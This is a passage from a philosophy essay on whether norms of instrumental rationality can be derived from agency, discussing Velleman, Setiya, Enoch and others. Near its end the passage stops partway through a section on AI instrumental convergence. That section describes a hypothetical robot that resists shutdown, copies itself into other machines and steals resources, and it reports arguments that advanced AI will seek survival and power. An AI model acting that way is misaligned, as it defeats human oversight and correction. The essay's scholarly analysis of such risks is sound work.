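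Even this premise has been controversial. Richard Holton thinks Anscombe's example of a prisoner refutes it. The prisoner is as certain as he can be that he will break down under torture, but he intends not to. Brunero replies that the prisoner may intend only to hold out for as long as he can, which he doesn't think impossible. He also points out that intentions guide further planning. Someone writing a paper doesn't fetch a library book she thinks will be useless to her, and someone who was certain of failure would have to regard every step towards her end as useless.

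The explanations based on the medium and weak premises both assume that Mara believes she does not intend the means. Brunero's example of Alice challenges this assumption. Alice intends to pass a test and knows that she has to study, but studying slips her mind, and she never notices that she doesn't intend to do it. Bratman and the 2005 paper hold that failing to notice such a gap in one's plans is no excuse. If the strong premise were true, a cognitivist could explain Alice's fault. She would believe that she will pass and that she will pass only if she intends to study, but she would not have concluded that she intends to study. Without the strong premise, there may be nothing wrong with her beliefs.

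The weaker premises also don't explain why Mara can't rationally intend both to catch the train and not to catch it. She can consistently believe that catching it is possible and that not catching it is possible. And if intending something only means not believing that one will fail, she could have both intentions and no belief about whether she will catch it. So premises weak enough to allow for the cyclist seem too weak to explain the simple conflict of intentions that made cognitivism attractive.

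### Whether the beliefs explain the fault

Suppose a cognitivist overcame these problems and showed that everyone who is means-end incoherent also has incoherent beliefs. Brunero argues that this would not show that the incoherent beliefs *explain* what is wrong with means-end incoherence, since two faults can occur together without one explaining the other.

Brunero first points out that cognitivism leaves many other requirements unexplained. It is irrational, for example, to believe that one ought to do something and not intend to do it, and nobody has given a cognitivist explanation of this. If another theory could explain both this requirement and means-end coherence, we would have reason to prefer it. This gives Brunero's claim only a little support, because he does not offer such a theory here and similar requirements can have different sources.

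His more serious objection is about how people should respond to incoherence. When we notice that our beliefs conflict, we should revise the one the evidence supports least. Mara has excellent evidence that she doesn't intend to set an alarm, because she can tell by introspection. Suppose she is also certain that she won't catch the train unless she intends to set one. The evidence then favours concluding that she won't catch the train, which would mean giving up her end. Almost anyone who noticed their own means-end incoherence would be in the same position, so if the requirements on belief explained means-end coherence, people would nearly always have to abandon their ends. But it is at least as reasonable for Mara to decide to set the alarm.

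A cognitivist can reply that Mara is able to change the facts. Once she decides to set the alarm, her evidence about what she intends changes, and she can revise her belief without ignoring any of that evidence. So the standards for belief *allow* her to decide, but they don't explain why deciding is a good way to respond to her mistake.

We can see this by comparing Mara with her sister, who expects her on the train. The sister also believes that Mara will be on it only if she decides tonight to set an alarm. She then learns that Mara hasn't decided to and won't. If she still expects Mara, her beliefs conflict in the same way as Mara's, and she can resolve the conflict just by no longer expecting her. Mara, too, can stop expecting to be on the train, but she can also set the alarm, which would correct her mistake. This suggests that part of her mistake concerns what she is doing about her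 end, not just what she believes about tomorrow.

So Brunero seems right that a perfect match would not be enough, though his objection doesn't prove that beliefs play no part in the explanation. In *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Sylvan also denies that requirements on belief can explain the structure of practical rationality, but he thinks we can do without a separate notion of instrumental rationality.

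The requirements on belief are themselves open to question. Raz observes that if someone's beliefs are inconsistent, at least one of them must be false, but it doesn't follow that she ought to give up any particular one. Some logical paradoxes consist of claims that each look true but cannot all be true, and a person may have no good reason to reject one rather than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that similar questions arise about closure. Even a successful cognitivist would then have explained one requirement of coherence by another whose authority is also in doubt.

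### What a norm of belief would require

This explanation would still be valuable if it succeeded. If the strong premise were true and Setiya could close the gap, the requirement of means-end coherence would follow from what it is to intend something, together with standards that apply to beliefs anyway. The requirement would apply in every case, including Mara's single lapse tonight. It would apply to both the poisoner and the doctor without giving the poisoner any reason to obtain poison, since his fault would be like that of someone whose beliefs conflict. Setiya could accept all this and still deny that agency supplies standards of *practical* reason.

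However, the norm would not determine which desires anyone should satisfy. Mara's passing desire to count the tiles doesn't involve a belief that she will count them, so she can walk past the wall without any conflict in her beliefs. The norm also might not apply to some agents. If Majors is right, chimpanzees and very young children act intentionally without the beliefs about success that the derivation needs.

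The norm would not even favour Mara's catching the train. She could admit that she isn't going to get up in time and message her sister to say she won't be coming. If she then didn't set an alarm, she would be just as coherent as if she had set one.

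## Velleman's aim of self-understanding and the norm it yields

Velleman, like Setiya, takes intentions to be a kind of belief, but he gives these beliefs a larger role because he thinks agents also have a motive to know what they are doing and to understand why. He thinks behaviour counts as action only when this motive helps to guide it. If he is right, the motive sets a standard for every action. Serving one's desires is usually one way to meet that standard.

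### The aims of belief and action

Velleman models action on belief. As Clark reconstructs the theory in *Special Issue VII* (Clark, Schapiro and colleagues, 2014), a journal symposium on Velleman's work, to believe something is to represent it as true in an attempt to get the truth about it. Someone who daydreams about slaying a dragon represents it as true that she is slaying one, but she doesn't believe it, because she isn't trying to get the truth. Truth is therefore the constitutive aim of belief, and beliefs succeed or fail by that standard. The aim also determines what counts as a reason for belief. A man's gold ring is a reason to believe that he is married because it indicates that the belief would be true.

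This aim doesn't always prevail. People tend to overestimate their own popularity, for example. But Velleman (2004), in *Replies to Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason*, points out that even a biased belief usually responds to signs of the truth, unlike a fantasy. Believers aim to believe a thing only if it is true, not to collect as many truths as possible. Similarly, in Velleman's view, agents aim to do a thing only if it makes sense to them.

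Velleman thinks that guidance by self-understanding turns mere behaviour into action, and his example is crying. At first you sob uncontrollably. Then you realise what you are crying about, see that it makes sense to cry, and settle into a good cry. Your grief is the same as before, but your understanding of it now helps keep you crying. Velleman says that if you had been unable to think of a cause, your tears would have tapered off.

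Velleman compares self-understanding with efficiency, which nobody can pursue by itself; people pursue other goals and try to pursue them efficiently. Similarly, a person who cries is not crying in order to understand herself. If Mara closes a door because of a cold draught, her goal is to stay warm, and her aim of understanding herself affects which of her goals she acts on, and how.

### Intentions as expectations that fulfil themselves

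According to Velleman, an agent wants to know what she is doing while she is doing it, and she achieves this by not doing anything until she knows that she is going to do it. Suppose a diner likes both the soup and the salad, and comes to expect that she will have the salad. If she then ordered the soup, she would be doing something she didn't expect and would briefly not know what she was doing. Expecting to have the salad therefore leads her to order it, because her wish to know what she is doing adds to her liking for salad.

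The wish for self-knowledge only reinforces or opposes motives that she already has. If she hated salad, expecting to eat it might not be enough to make her do so.

Velleman identifies intentions with expectations of this kind. Holton (2009), in *Velleman on Intention*, notes that the definition also requires the expectation to be motivated by a desire for it to come true. He illustrates the need for this condition with an insomniac who believes he won't fall asleep. The belief keeps him awake, and he knows it does, but he doesn't intend to stay awake. If he had formed the belief because he wanted to stay awake, it would be more plausible to say that he intended to.

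Holton also reports two worries that Rae Langton raised about a box containing a card that has whatever colour you believe it has. It is unclear whether you could form a belief about the card's colour, or whether you ought to, since beliefs are supposed to fit the world rather than shape it. *Practical Reflection* (1992), a review of Velleman's 1989 book of the same name, presses the second worry. Velleman wrote that you are entitled to predict whatever lunch you like, because you will have whatever you predict. The review argues that nothing justifies the prediction until you have made it, so it cannot be knowledge, and fulfilling it cannot be a way to gain knowledge.

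This is a serious objection to how the diner forms her belief, because her evidence doesn't favour the salad over the soup, but it is a less serious objection to her keeping it. Once she expects to have the salad, she has good evidence that she will, because she knows that her expectations about lunch usually come true. Velleman has to accept the unusual claim that people may form some beliefs before they have evidence for them, provided that they have the evidence once they have the belief. The claim is less surprising when the belief is formed by choosing, since choosing is itself an unusual way to find out what will happen.

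### Reasons as considerations that make an action intelligible

The diner knows from her expectation what she will do. Velleman thinks that agents also want to know why, and the philosopher Jonathan Dancy complained that he slides from the "what" to the "why". Velleman answers that agents want a description of their action that implicitly explains it. If Dancy wonders what he is doing in a shoe shop, "buying shoes I don't need" is true but doesn't help, because it doesn't explain why he would buy them.

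For Velleman, a reason for an action is a consideration in light of which the action would make sense, and a reason against it is one that would make it harder to understand. Dancy's knowledge that he doesn't need shoes is therefore a reason against buying them. Velleman uses "make sense" as a scientist might, to mean "be explainable", so an action makes sense to an agent when she can explain it by her motives, habits, other traits and circumstances. If the phrase meant "be what one has most reason to do", the definition would be circular.

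Hussain (2004), in *The Guise of a Reason*, discusses Velleman's example of someone who sees a glass about to fall. She thinks "I want to save the glass" and "I could save it by extending my hand", and concludes "So I will extend my hand." On the standard story of action, the first thought simply expresses her desire, but on Velleman's account it expresses her *awareness* of the desire, which helps her see why she would extend her hand. The desire then moves her, and so does her understanding of what she would be doing if she acted on it. If only the desire moved her, as may happen when someone grabs at a glass without thinking, she would have acted on a motive but not for a reason.

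### Deriving the instrumental norm

Velleman says that the norm of doing what makes sense can "subsume and explain" the norm of instrumental justification. His theory supplies roughly these steps:

1. Action aims at the agent's understanding of what she is doing.
2. So a consideration counts in favour of an action if it would help her to understand the action.
3. People's desires, together with their beliefs about means, often explain what they do.
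4. So the fact that an action would serve one of her desires usually helps to make it intelligible to her.
5. So this fact usually gives her a reason to do it.

Step 1 supplies the standard that the Humean derivation lacked, and desires matter only because of what they explain. (Whether the aim in step 1 has any authority over agents is a separate question.)

Other things also explain what people do, so they can give reasons in the same way. Velleman lists some everyday answers to the question "Why?" A man might whistle because he is happy, worry about someone's problems because they are friends, keep a woman's picture on his wall because he admires her, or arrive early because he is punctual. Velleman thinks that inventing a goal for each of these would distort most of the answers, since the happy man, for example, isn't whistling to achieve anything.

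Velleman extends the idea to decision theory, whose axioms require people's preferences to be coherent. For example, anyone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water should prefer tea to water. Velleman argues that these axioms are norms because someone whose preferences satisfy them can describe herself in a unified way, and so know what she is doing.

### Mara's whim and a smoker who has quit

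Mara sees nothing good in counting the tiles, but Velleman doesn't require her to, because he rejects the guise of the good. If she stopped to count them, "I just felt like it" would explain what she was doing, though not very well, since she may not know why she felt like it. Counting would fit what she knows about herself if she had ten minutes to wait and often passed the time this way, but she would be baffled to find herself doing it when her train was about to leave. Her whim is therefore at most a slight reason, and easily outweighed.

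Velleman says that a reason that cites a motive must cite one that moves the agent. If Mara's whim is so weak that it wouldn't make her stop even if she expected to stop, it couldn't explain her stopping, so it seems to give her no reason to stop. Under the desire-satisfaction norm, it would still give her one.

A person's idea of herself can also outweigh her desires. Suppose Ines gave up smoking three months ago. At a party she craves a cigarette, and a friend offers her one. The craving would explain her taking it. But she thinks of herself as someone who has quit, and in that light taking it would be puzzling and refusing it would make sense. Velleman gives a similar example in which someone asks a guest why he isn't having any wine, and he answers, "Because I don't drink."

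A Humean will say that Ines refuses because she wants to stay healthy or to keep her resolution. She probably does have these desires, and they help to explain her refusal. But on Velleman's theory, "I don't smoke" can count in favour of refusing even if the craving is stronger than all her desires to abstain. The strength of a desire matters only so far as it affects what it would make sense for her to do.

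Ines's idea of herself has to be accurate, or at least able to become accurate. If she has given up smoking seven times and bought cigarettes this morning, "I don't smoke" explains very little about her. Velleman allows some wishful thinking. People sometimes become brave partly by thinking of themselves as brave, and Ines may become a non-smoker partly by expecting to behave like one. But someone who is used to this may not notice when thinking of herself a certain way has stopped making it true. She then tries to act on a disposition she doesn't have, and fails. This is how Velleman explains weakness of will.

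In the symposium, Tamar Schapiro describes a similar experience. She sits down to grade papers and finds an hour later that she has only browsed the web, answered emails and shopped. She might naturally say, "I don't know what I've been doing!" Velleman replies that this is the kind of failure of self-understanding he has in mind.

These cases show how Velleman's norm differs from the desire-satisfaction norm, on which every desire counts, whatever else is true of the agent. On Velleman's theory, the fact that an action serves a desire counts only when, and only because, that fact would help the agent understand what she was doing. Her emotions, habits and idea of herself can count in the same way even when they serve no desire, and can make it more reasonable to leave even a strong desire unsatisfied.

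Someone might object that the wish to understand oneself is also a desire, so Velleman has only told people to satisfy that desire. He replies that self-understanding is not an end in the ordinary sense, because agents don't think of themselves as pursuing it or weigh it against their other ends. Ines's aim of understanding herself makes her craving and the fact that she quit relevant to what she should do, but she doesn't weigh the craving against the pleasure of being intelligible.

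### How the theory changed between 1989 and 2009

In *Practical Reflection* (1989), Velleman placed a desire for self-knowledge at the centre of all human behaviour. In the essays collected in *The Possibility of Practical Reason* (2000), he argued that nothing could count as acting for a reason unless action had a constitutive aim. This aim did not have to be one of the agent's desires, because mechanisms inside her that she knew nothing about could regulate her behaviour instead. He also hoped to reduce the norms of belief to natural facts about how people's minds work.

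Three critics, Dancy, Alfred Mele and Hussain, replied to the collection in 2004. Mele proposed other aims that action might have. Velleman answered that a constitutive aim provides a criterion of success, but not every criterion of success comes from such an aim. For example, a contributor to a symposium on a book succeeds only if he addresses the views in the book, but he can contribute without trying to address them.

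Hussain asked how seeing that a consideration would explain an action could amount to seeing that it justifies the action. In response, Velleman withdrew his suggestion that the aim might belong to some mechanism rather than to the agent. If it did, she could regard it from outside, as she might an allergy to cats. He now said that the inclination to understand oneself *is* the agent, in the sense that it plays the agent's role in producing action.

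He also gave up the attempt to reduce the norms of belief to natural facts, under the influence of the philosopher Nishi Shah. Singh explains the difficulty Shah raised in *What's in an Aim?*. When people deliberate about whether to believe something, they consider only whether it is true. A disposition to seek the truth that was strong enough to explain this would leave no room for wishful thinking, but one weak enough to allow for wishful thinking would not explain it.

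Velleman's new proposal was that people whose thinking already tends towards the truth adopt truth as a norm. This makes them more consistent, and so helps them understand themselves. In the same way, people who already tend to do what makes sense adopt a norm of doing so. This is a significant concession for anyone who hoped to derive a norm from agency alone, because agents must also accept the norm, even if their nature inclines them to accept it.

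*How We Get Along* (2009) compares agents to improvising actors who play themselves. Mara is both the performer and her own audience, so she has to make sense to herself, and what makes sense for her depends partly on what the other performers do. In a review of the same title, Hazlett (2009) notes that most of the book's positions come from Velleman's earlier work. Velleman kept the main idea despite his retractions, and in his 2014 reply to Clark he still says that self-understanding provides a standard for every action because every action aims at it.

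### When the most intelligible action seems wrong

The ruler who can stay in power only by killing his rival is a problem for Velleman too. Suppose the ruler has always been ruthless and knows it. Killing the rival would make sense to him and sparing the rival would astonish him, so on Velleman's theory he seems to have more reason to kill the rival than to spare him.

According to the publisher's description of *How We Get Along*, Velleman argues that practical reasoning is "pro-moral" but doesn't require moral action. He doesn't claim that reason always favours morality. Clark takes the argument to be that people who try to make sense to themselves and one another will, in the very long run, develop ways of living together that look like a morality. That may be true, but it won't help the rival.

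The problem also arises outside morality. Suppose Ines has failed to quit so often that she thinks of herself as a hopeless case. Another relapse would be the most intelligible thing she could do, and asking a doctor for help would be out of character. Velleman can reply that she also wants to get better, which would explain asking for help, and that she could come to understand herself differently. But her past failures still make asking for help less intelligible, so on his theory they count against it. They may well be evidence that the attempt won't work, but it is hard to believe that being out of character is itself a reason not to try.

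Justin D'Arms raises a related difficulty for Velleman's extension of his theory to emotions. On Velleman's account, something is funny if it makes sense to be amused by it. D'Arms imagines laughing at a story told by an attractive date and realising the next day that it wasn't funny. His laughter made sense, since he was enjoying the evening and wanted to get on with her. He suggests that only some of the considerations that make a response intelligible also make it appropriate to its object.

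Velleman replies in part by separating what you laugh at from the circumstances that help make you laugh. Indigestion may contribute to your anger at another driver, but you aren't angry at the indigestion. This useful distinction is harder to apply to Ines. Her history of failure helps explain why she would smoke, and Velleman needs a way to deny that it also counts in favour of smoking. If he says that only some explanations justify, the aim of understanding oneself no longer determines by itself what counts as a reason.

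### Whether action needs the extra motive

Setiya's own theory accounts for agents' beliefs about what they are doing without a desire for self-knowledge, so he thinks the motive Velleman posits is unnecessary. Silverstein answers that the motive would also explain how these beliefs lead to action, which he thinks Setiya leaves unexplained. He adds that action raises other puzzles, including how agents, and not just events inside them, can bring things about, how several people can share an intention, and why the future seems open to someone who is deciding what to do.

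Velleman has an explanation for each of these. The future seems open to the diner, for example, because either prediction about her lunch would come true if she made it. Even if her motives have already determined that she will choose the salad, she isn't mistaken about the evidence when she considers predicting the soup. Velleman thinks explanations like this make the hypothesis that action aims at self-understanding worth exploring, but he doesn't regard them as proof.

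This seems a fair description of what they achieve. Setiya's complaint is too quick if it rests on a single puzzle. But Silverstein's reply depends on how good Velleman's other explanations are, and Setiya could try to solve the same puzzles with fewer assumptions.

Another problem is that several of these explanations seem to need only part of Velleman's aim. The diner needs to know *what* she will eat, and her expectation could give her that knowledge even if she had no interest in why she prefers salad. Deriving the instrumental norm requires an interest in why people act, because desires enter the derivation only as explanations of what people do. If agents wanted only to know what they were doing, Mara could satisfy that wish by expecting to count the tiles and then counting them, whether or not she had any desire to.

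Katsafanas raises a more general doubt of this kind in *Constitutivism*. Velleman argues that a standing desire for self-understanding best accounts for agents' practical knowledge. Katsafanas counts this among the arguments that start from a thin account of action and end up relying on a rich one. If he is right, Velleman hasn't shown that the aim is present in everything that ordinarily counts as action.

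### Whether all agents share one aim

Clark grants Velleman's account of action for the sake of argument but denies that all agents must share a motive. Anyone searching for her keys must want to find them, and anyone searching for a dog must want to find it, but it doesn't follow that everyone who searches has a general desire to find things. Similarly, a cook making shrimp Alfredo may be trying to make sense of what he is doing with the shrimp while sighing without noticing it or trying to make sense of it. Each action could have its own local aim of intelligibility, with no single aim behind them all.

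Velleman replies that a local aim could not guide a choice. Before the cook decides to make shrimp Alfredo, he doesn't yet have the aim of making it in a way he understands. He is comparing it with other dinners, and Velleman thinks he is looking for the one that makes most sense. That requires an aim that covers all the options.

The reply shows that Velleman's own theory needs the general aim, because he thinks we choose by comparing how much sense the options make. But someone might choose dinner by asking what would taste best, and fully understand what he was doing once he had chosen. The reply gives readers who don't already accept Velleman's account of choice little reason to think that this person must also be asking which dinner would make most sense.

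Clark suggests that Velleman could settle for a claim about human beings, who may be unable to stop wanting to understand themselves even if other agents could. Velleman cites more than fifty years of research in social psychology that provides some evidence for such a motive. In this research, people come to believe what experimenters have induced them to say, and display emotions that experimenters have led them to attribute to themselves. He takes this to show that people are strongly motivated to match their behaviour to their idea of themselves, mostly without realising it. But the experiments cannot show that a creature without this motive would be unable to act.

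Velleman also limits his claim that every action aims at self-understanding to "full-blooded" action. When Mele objected that he considered only action of this kind, Velleman agreed. He is interested in cases where someone deliberates between possible futures and brings one of them about for a good reason, and he thinks that ordinary gum-chewing raises few interesting questions by comparison. A creature could pursue its goals skilfully without ever trying to make sense of itself. On Velleman's theory, it would not be an agent in the full sense and would have no reasons at all, including reasons to take the means to its goals.

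## Whether an aim that agents cannot avoid has authority over them

Even if Velleman is right that every action aims at self-understanding, Mara could still wonder why she should care about achieving that aim. Enoch's *Agency, shmagency* (2006) turns this doubt into an objection to every form of constitutivism. Enoch grants for the sake of argument that action has a constitutive aim, whether it is self-understanding or, as he reads Korsgaard, constituting oneself as a unified agent. He then imagines a "shmagent", a being who lacks this aim but is otherwise as similar to an agent as possible. If we tell the shmagent that she isn't an agent and that her movements aren't actions, she can reply that she is happy with "shmactions".

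Enoch compares her to a man who moves chess pieces around because he likes how they look on the board. If we tell him that the rules forbid putting his king on a certain square, he can ignore us, because he has no reason to play chess. Likewise, Enoch argues, the aim of action gives reasons only to someone who has a reason to be an agent. Perhaps everyone has such a reason. But constitutivists can't derive that reason from the aim, since the aim's authority would depend on it. They would have to accept at least one reason that does not come from the nature of agency, although they had hoped to explain all reasons by appeal to agency.

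### Whether anyone can ask the question from outside

Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that agency differs from chess because nobody can question agency from outside it. We act as agents in everything we do intentionally, including taking up chess and giving it up. We can decide whether chess is worth playing without making a move in chess, but we exercise agency even in deciding whether agency is worth having, because weighing reasons is something agents do.

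A shmagent who asks for reasons and argues about the answers is therefore an agent. If she only recites the words of Enoch's objection without meaning them, she doesn't threaten constitutivism. Ferrero doesn't deny that people can stop being agents, for example by falling asleep or dying. But someone who decides to kill herself still acts as an agent when she makes the decision and carries it out.

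Enoch suggested that a person who can't leave the game might still play it under protest. This can happen in chess, where someone playing at gunpoint may make only legal moves and care about nothing except staying alive. Ferrero says that such a player is only pretending to play. But pretending is an intentional action, so nobody can merely pretend to be an agent.

Ferrero's reply helps Velleman only if the agency we can't escape is the kind that has the constitutive aim. As Katsafanas points out, if "action" means any intentional activity, the idea of an intentional shmaction is contradictory. If a constitutivist means something richer by "action", people may be able to act intentionally without acting in that richer sense. Ferrero argues only about agency in general, which he describes as a capacity to act on reasons and to ask for and give them. So he may have shown that whoever raises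 Enoch's question responds to reasons, but not that she wants to understand herself. For example, someone who chooses her dinner by what would taste best could also ask why self-understanding matters.

### Whether being unable to stop gives anyone a reason

Enoch returned to the objection in *Shmagency Revisited*, his chapter in Brady's *New Waves in Metaethics* (2011). He grants that we cannot avoid being agents, and even that we cannot avoid caring about the constitutive aim, but he denies that this answers his question. If someone asks why she should care about understanding herself, pointing out that she already does care doesn't show that she should.

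His example is his own patriotism. He thinks patriotism is morally unjustified, but the national anthem and the success of local teams move him, and he has tried and failed to stop caring. He can still ask whether he should care how his country's tennis team does in the Davis Cup, and he is fairly confident that he shouldn't.

Velleman suggests that if we can't help having an aim, the question whether we should have it is moot. Enoch may be wasting his time debating whether to give up his patriotism if he can't give it up. But constitutivists are supposed to explain what makes something a reason, so they must still answer the question even if nobody could act on the answer.

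Pointing out that anyone who raises the question must already be an agent does not help either. Enoch imagines a philosopher who argues, in a journal article, that philosophers should stop writing journal articles. She has not followed her own advice, but her arguments may be good, and other philosophers who write articles would still have to answer them. Likewise, constitutivists need to know whether the aim they attribute to everyone is worth having, even if no real shmagent could ask them. Ferrero accepts that his strategy disarms this kind of sceptic without refuting him, which is a limitation if constitutivism was supposed to prove the sceptic wrong.

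Katsafanas thinks Enoch has misdescribed the constitutivists' inference, which is that we have reason to achieve whatever we can't help *aiming* at, not that we should do whatever we can't help doing. A stumble can succeed or fail if I aim to stumble, as I might when acting in a play, but not if I just catch my foot on a crack in the pavement. On this view any aim provides a reason, so an alcoholic who aims to have another drink has a reason to have one, although other reasons may outweigh it. If an aim is inescapable, the only difference is that everybody has the reason it provides.

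This makes the inference clearer, but it depends on a principle that Katsafanas calls Success, which is itself an instrumental norm. Someone deriving other norms from agency might be entitled to assume Success, but someone deriving an instrumental norm cannot assume it without presupposing the sort of norm she set out to prove.

Katsafanas also considers weaker principles, since Success implies that a terrorist has a reason to plant his bomb. Perhaps an activity's aim gives someone reasons only if she has a reason to engage in the activity. Enoch's question would then arise again, unless action is an exception because nobody can avoid it. Or perhaps rationality requires only that people either take the necessary and available means to an activity's aim or give up the activity. Since we can't give up acting, we would have to take the means to action's aim. But this principle is itself a requirement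 about means and ends, so a derivation of such a requirement can't start from it.

### Whether the aim can justify itself

Velleman agrees that we can ask for a reason to pursue self-understanding. On his theory, this amounts to asking whether pursuing it makes sense, and he thinks it does, so the aim meets its own standard. If someone wants a reason that doesn't depend on any aim, Velleman thinks she hasn't asked a complete question. Enoch illustrates Velleman's point with someone who asks "How can I play well?" without saying which game she means.

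But Enoch thinks the two questions differ. "How can I play well?" immediately sounds incomplete, whereas "Why should I care about understanding myself?" does not. This is evidence that the second question makes sense as asked. He concedes that the evidence could be outweighed if Velleman's theory explained enough other things. But a rival theory could include all of Velleman's explanations and add that there is simply a reason to understand oneself, which need not come from any aim. On that theory, the second question would make sense.

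The circularity in Velleman's answer may be harmless. Enoch himself thinks that a very basic standard can sometimes be justified by appeal to itself, though he wants an account of which circular justifications are acceptable. Ferrero notes that the rules of chess determine which moves are correct, and that it is meaningless to ask whether the rules are correct moves. But we can ask whether there is any reason to play. Similarly, the standards of agency might determine what counts as a reason, and we could then use them to ask whether there is a reason to be an agent.

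Ferrero doesn't promise that the answer will be yes. If it were no, the agent would face a paradox. She would have a reason to immediately stop responding to reasons, but any step she took to stop would itself be a response to a reason.

For some people, Velleman's standard does seem to give an unfavourable answer. A committed utilitarian, for example, believes that only the happiness an action produces counts in favour of it. Velleman accepts that people's ideas of themselves affect which considerations it makes sense for them to take seriously, so it makes sense for the utilitarian to ignore everything except happiness. When she asks whether self-understanding is worth pursuing, it makes most sense for her to conclude that it is worth pursuing only when it makes people happier. She can therefore deliberate correctly by Velleman's standard and still find it arbitrary that this standard should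 determine what her reasons are.

Velleman could reply that the aim continues to guide the utilitarian whatever she thinks of it. That may be true, but the same is true of Enoch's patriotism. The reply is also hard to reconcile with one attraction of Velleman's theory. He hoped to show that people's reasons depend on their motives but that some reasons apply to everyone, because all agents share one motive. Philosophers who tie reasons to motives usually make an exception for motives that a person disowns, such as an addict's unwanted craving. The utilitarian may disown the aim of self-understanding in much the same way, at least as a standard for what she has reason to do.

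### Silverstein's theory of what reasons are

In *The Shmagency Question* (2015), Silverstein argues that philosophers on both sides have misunderstood where the authority of agency's norm comes from. He denies that this authority depends on agency validating itself, so he considers the debate about circularity irrelevant. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* likewise defends the possibility that agency gives agents reasons to act even if nobody has a reason to be an agent.

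That seems possible, since someone may have had no reason to become a parent and still have reasons to look after her child. So Enoch's comparison with chess does not by itself show that we need a reason to be agents. But a constitutivist still has to explain how an aim could give anyone a reason.

Silverstein (2016), in *Teleology and Normativity*, thinks an aim can't give an agent reasons by itself. If I aim to throw a ball of paper into the bin, I succeed if it lands there and fail if it lands on the floor. My aim determines what counts as success, but not whether I have any reason to succeed. Velleman's aim of self-understanding is a motive, and the fact that a motive moves people to do something doesn't show that they ought to do it. Adding the principle Success would connect the aim to reasons, but Success is itself a norm, and constitutivists promised to explain reasons without assuming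 any norms.

Silverstein solves this by combining constitutivism with a reduction, a theory that explains what reasons are without mentioning reasons or norms. Practical reasoning normally ends in action, so he takes the aim of action to be the aim of practical reasoning too. He then proposes that a reason for an action just is a consideration that figures in practical reasoning that achieves this aim. If the aim is self-understanding, the fact that Ines has given up smoking is a reason for her to refuse a cigarette because it figures in reasoning that enables her to understand what she is doing. Since being a reason consists in playing that role, he doesn't need a separate explanation of why the aim has authority.

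The obvious objection is a version of G. E. Moore's open question argument. Someone might agree that a consideration figures in successful practical reasoning and still ask whether it is a reason, which suggests that being a reason is different from figuring in such reasoning. Silverstein expects to overcome this objection but doesn't try to in the paper. The objection doesn't seem decisive, because people could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it is.

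The version of Ines who sees herself as hopeless is a harder case for the reduction. Combined with Velleman's account of the aim, the reduction still implies that her past failures are a reason to smoke. Anyone who cannot believe this will want to reject either the reduction or Velleman's account.

A Humean could also combine the reduction with a different aim, the satisfaction of the agent's desires. If practical reasoning had this aim, the desire-satisfaction norm would follow, and Mara would have some reason to count the tiles. This would supply the step from description to evaluation that the Humean derivation lacked. However, the Humean would still have to show that practical reasoning has this aim, and the norm would follow from agency only given a theory of reasons. Someone who believes that reasons depend on what is worth achieving, whatever anyone desires, would reject that theory,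 and facts about how people actually deliberate would not prove her wrong.

### Having an aim and having reason to pursue it

Enoch grants that agents have the aim and objects only to its authority. If he is right, the aim does not explain why agents ought to do anything, but it may still influence what they do.

His patriotism illustrates the difference. Friends who know him well could predict that he will be pleased if his country wins in the Davis Cup, even if they don't think he has any reason to be. His own belief that he has none shouldn't make them less confident. Similarly, if Velleman is right about what moves people, Ines will tend to refuse cigarettes that she would be puzzled to find herself smoking. We could predict this without deciding whether the prospect of being puzzled is a reason to refuse.

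A critic of such a prediction would have to argue that agents don't have the aim, or that it is too weak to make much difference. Setiya argues for the first when he explains people's knowledge of their own actions without a desire for self-knowledge. Katsafanas gives some support to the second by noting that someone can want to know about the Second World War and be satisfied with popular histories. People might likewise want some understanding of themselves without wanting as much as possible. In that case, Ines might take the cigarette and be content with "I felt like it" as an explanation. This would also be a problem for the aim's authority, because Velleman thinks the better reason is the one that would give her the better understanding of what she is doing.

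A norm can also have authority over people who often violate it. Suppose a philosopher proved that Mara must either decide to set her alarm or give up her intention to catch the train. Her sister, who is deciding whether to drive to the station in the morning, would learn more from how often Mara oversleeps than from the proof.

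## How arguments about AI move from agency to behaviour

People who try to predict what advanced AI systems will do are in much the same position as Mara's sister. The best-known such prediction is instrumental convergence, and its defenders seldom say whether it depends on a norm.

### The thesis and its qualifications

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". In a lecture on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot will try to stop people from turning it off, because it can't play chess when it is off. It will also break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. The goal of playing chess is enough to produce this behaviour, even if nobody gives the robot a wish to survive.

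Bostrom (2012) gave the standard statement of the instrumental convergence thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples are survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He combined this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligent system, one that far exceeds human abilities, might care only about calculating the decimals of pi, but we could still predict that it would want more computers.

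Bostrom qualified almost every item on his list. An agent has an instrumental reason to survive if its goal extends into the future, and even then it may care about surviving only to some degree. Knowledge and intelligence have drawbacks, and some agents are better off without them. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. Gathering resources may not be worth the effort for an agent that lacks the technology to do it efficiently or has powerful competitors. Even when an agent recognises a convergent reason, its actions may be hard to predict, because it may act on that reason in ways that don't occur to us.

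He also disliked the word "drive", which suggests an urge that willpower might resist. Most people file their tax returns because the trouble caused by not filing would get in the way of many other things they want, not because they have a drive to file.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who defend the thesis in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, state it more boldly. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page in the book's online supplement, compares AI systems to drivers, who have different destinations but nearly all need to stop for fuel. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to try to survive, improve itself, gather resources and prevent people from creating rivals to it. They say these aims are useful for almost any goal, and stress the "almost" because a superintelligence could care deeply about people. But they think current methods make it hard to predict or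 shape the goals a system ends up with.

### The missing premise

The argument for convergence goes roughly like this:

1. An advanced AI system will have final goals.
2. Certain means, such as resources and survival, would help to achieve most final goals in most situations.
3. The system will take the means to its goals.
4. So the system will probably try to survive and to gain resources.

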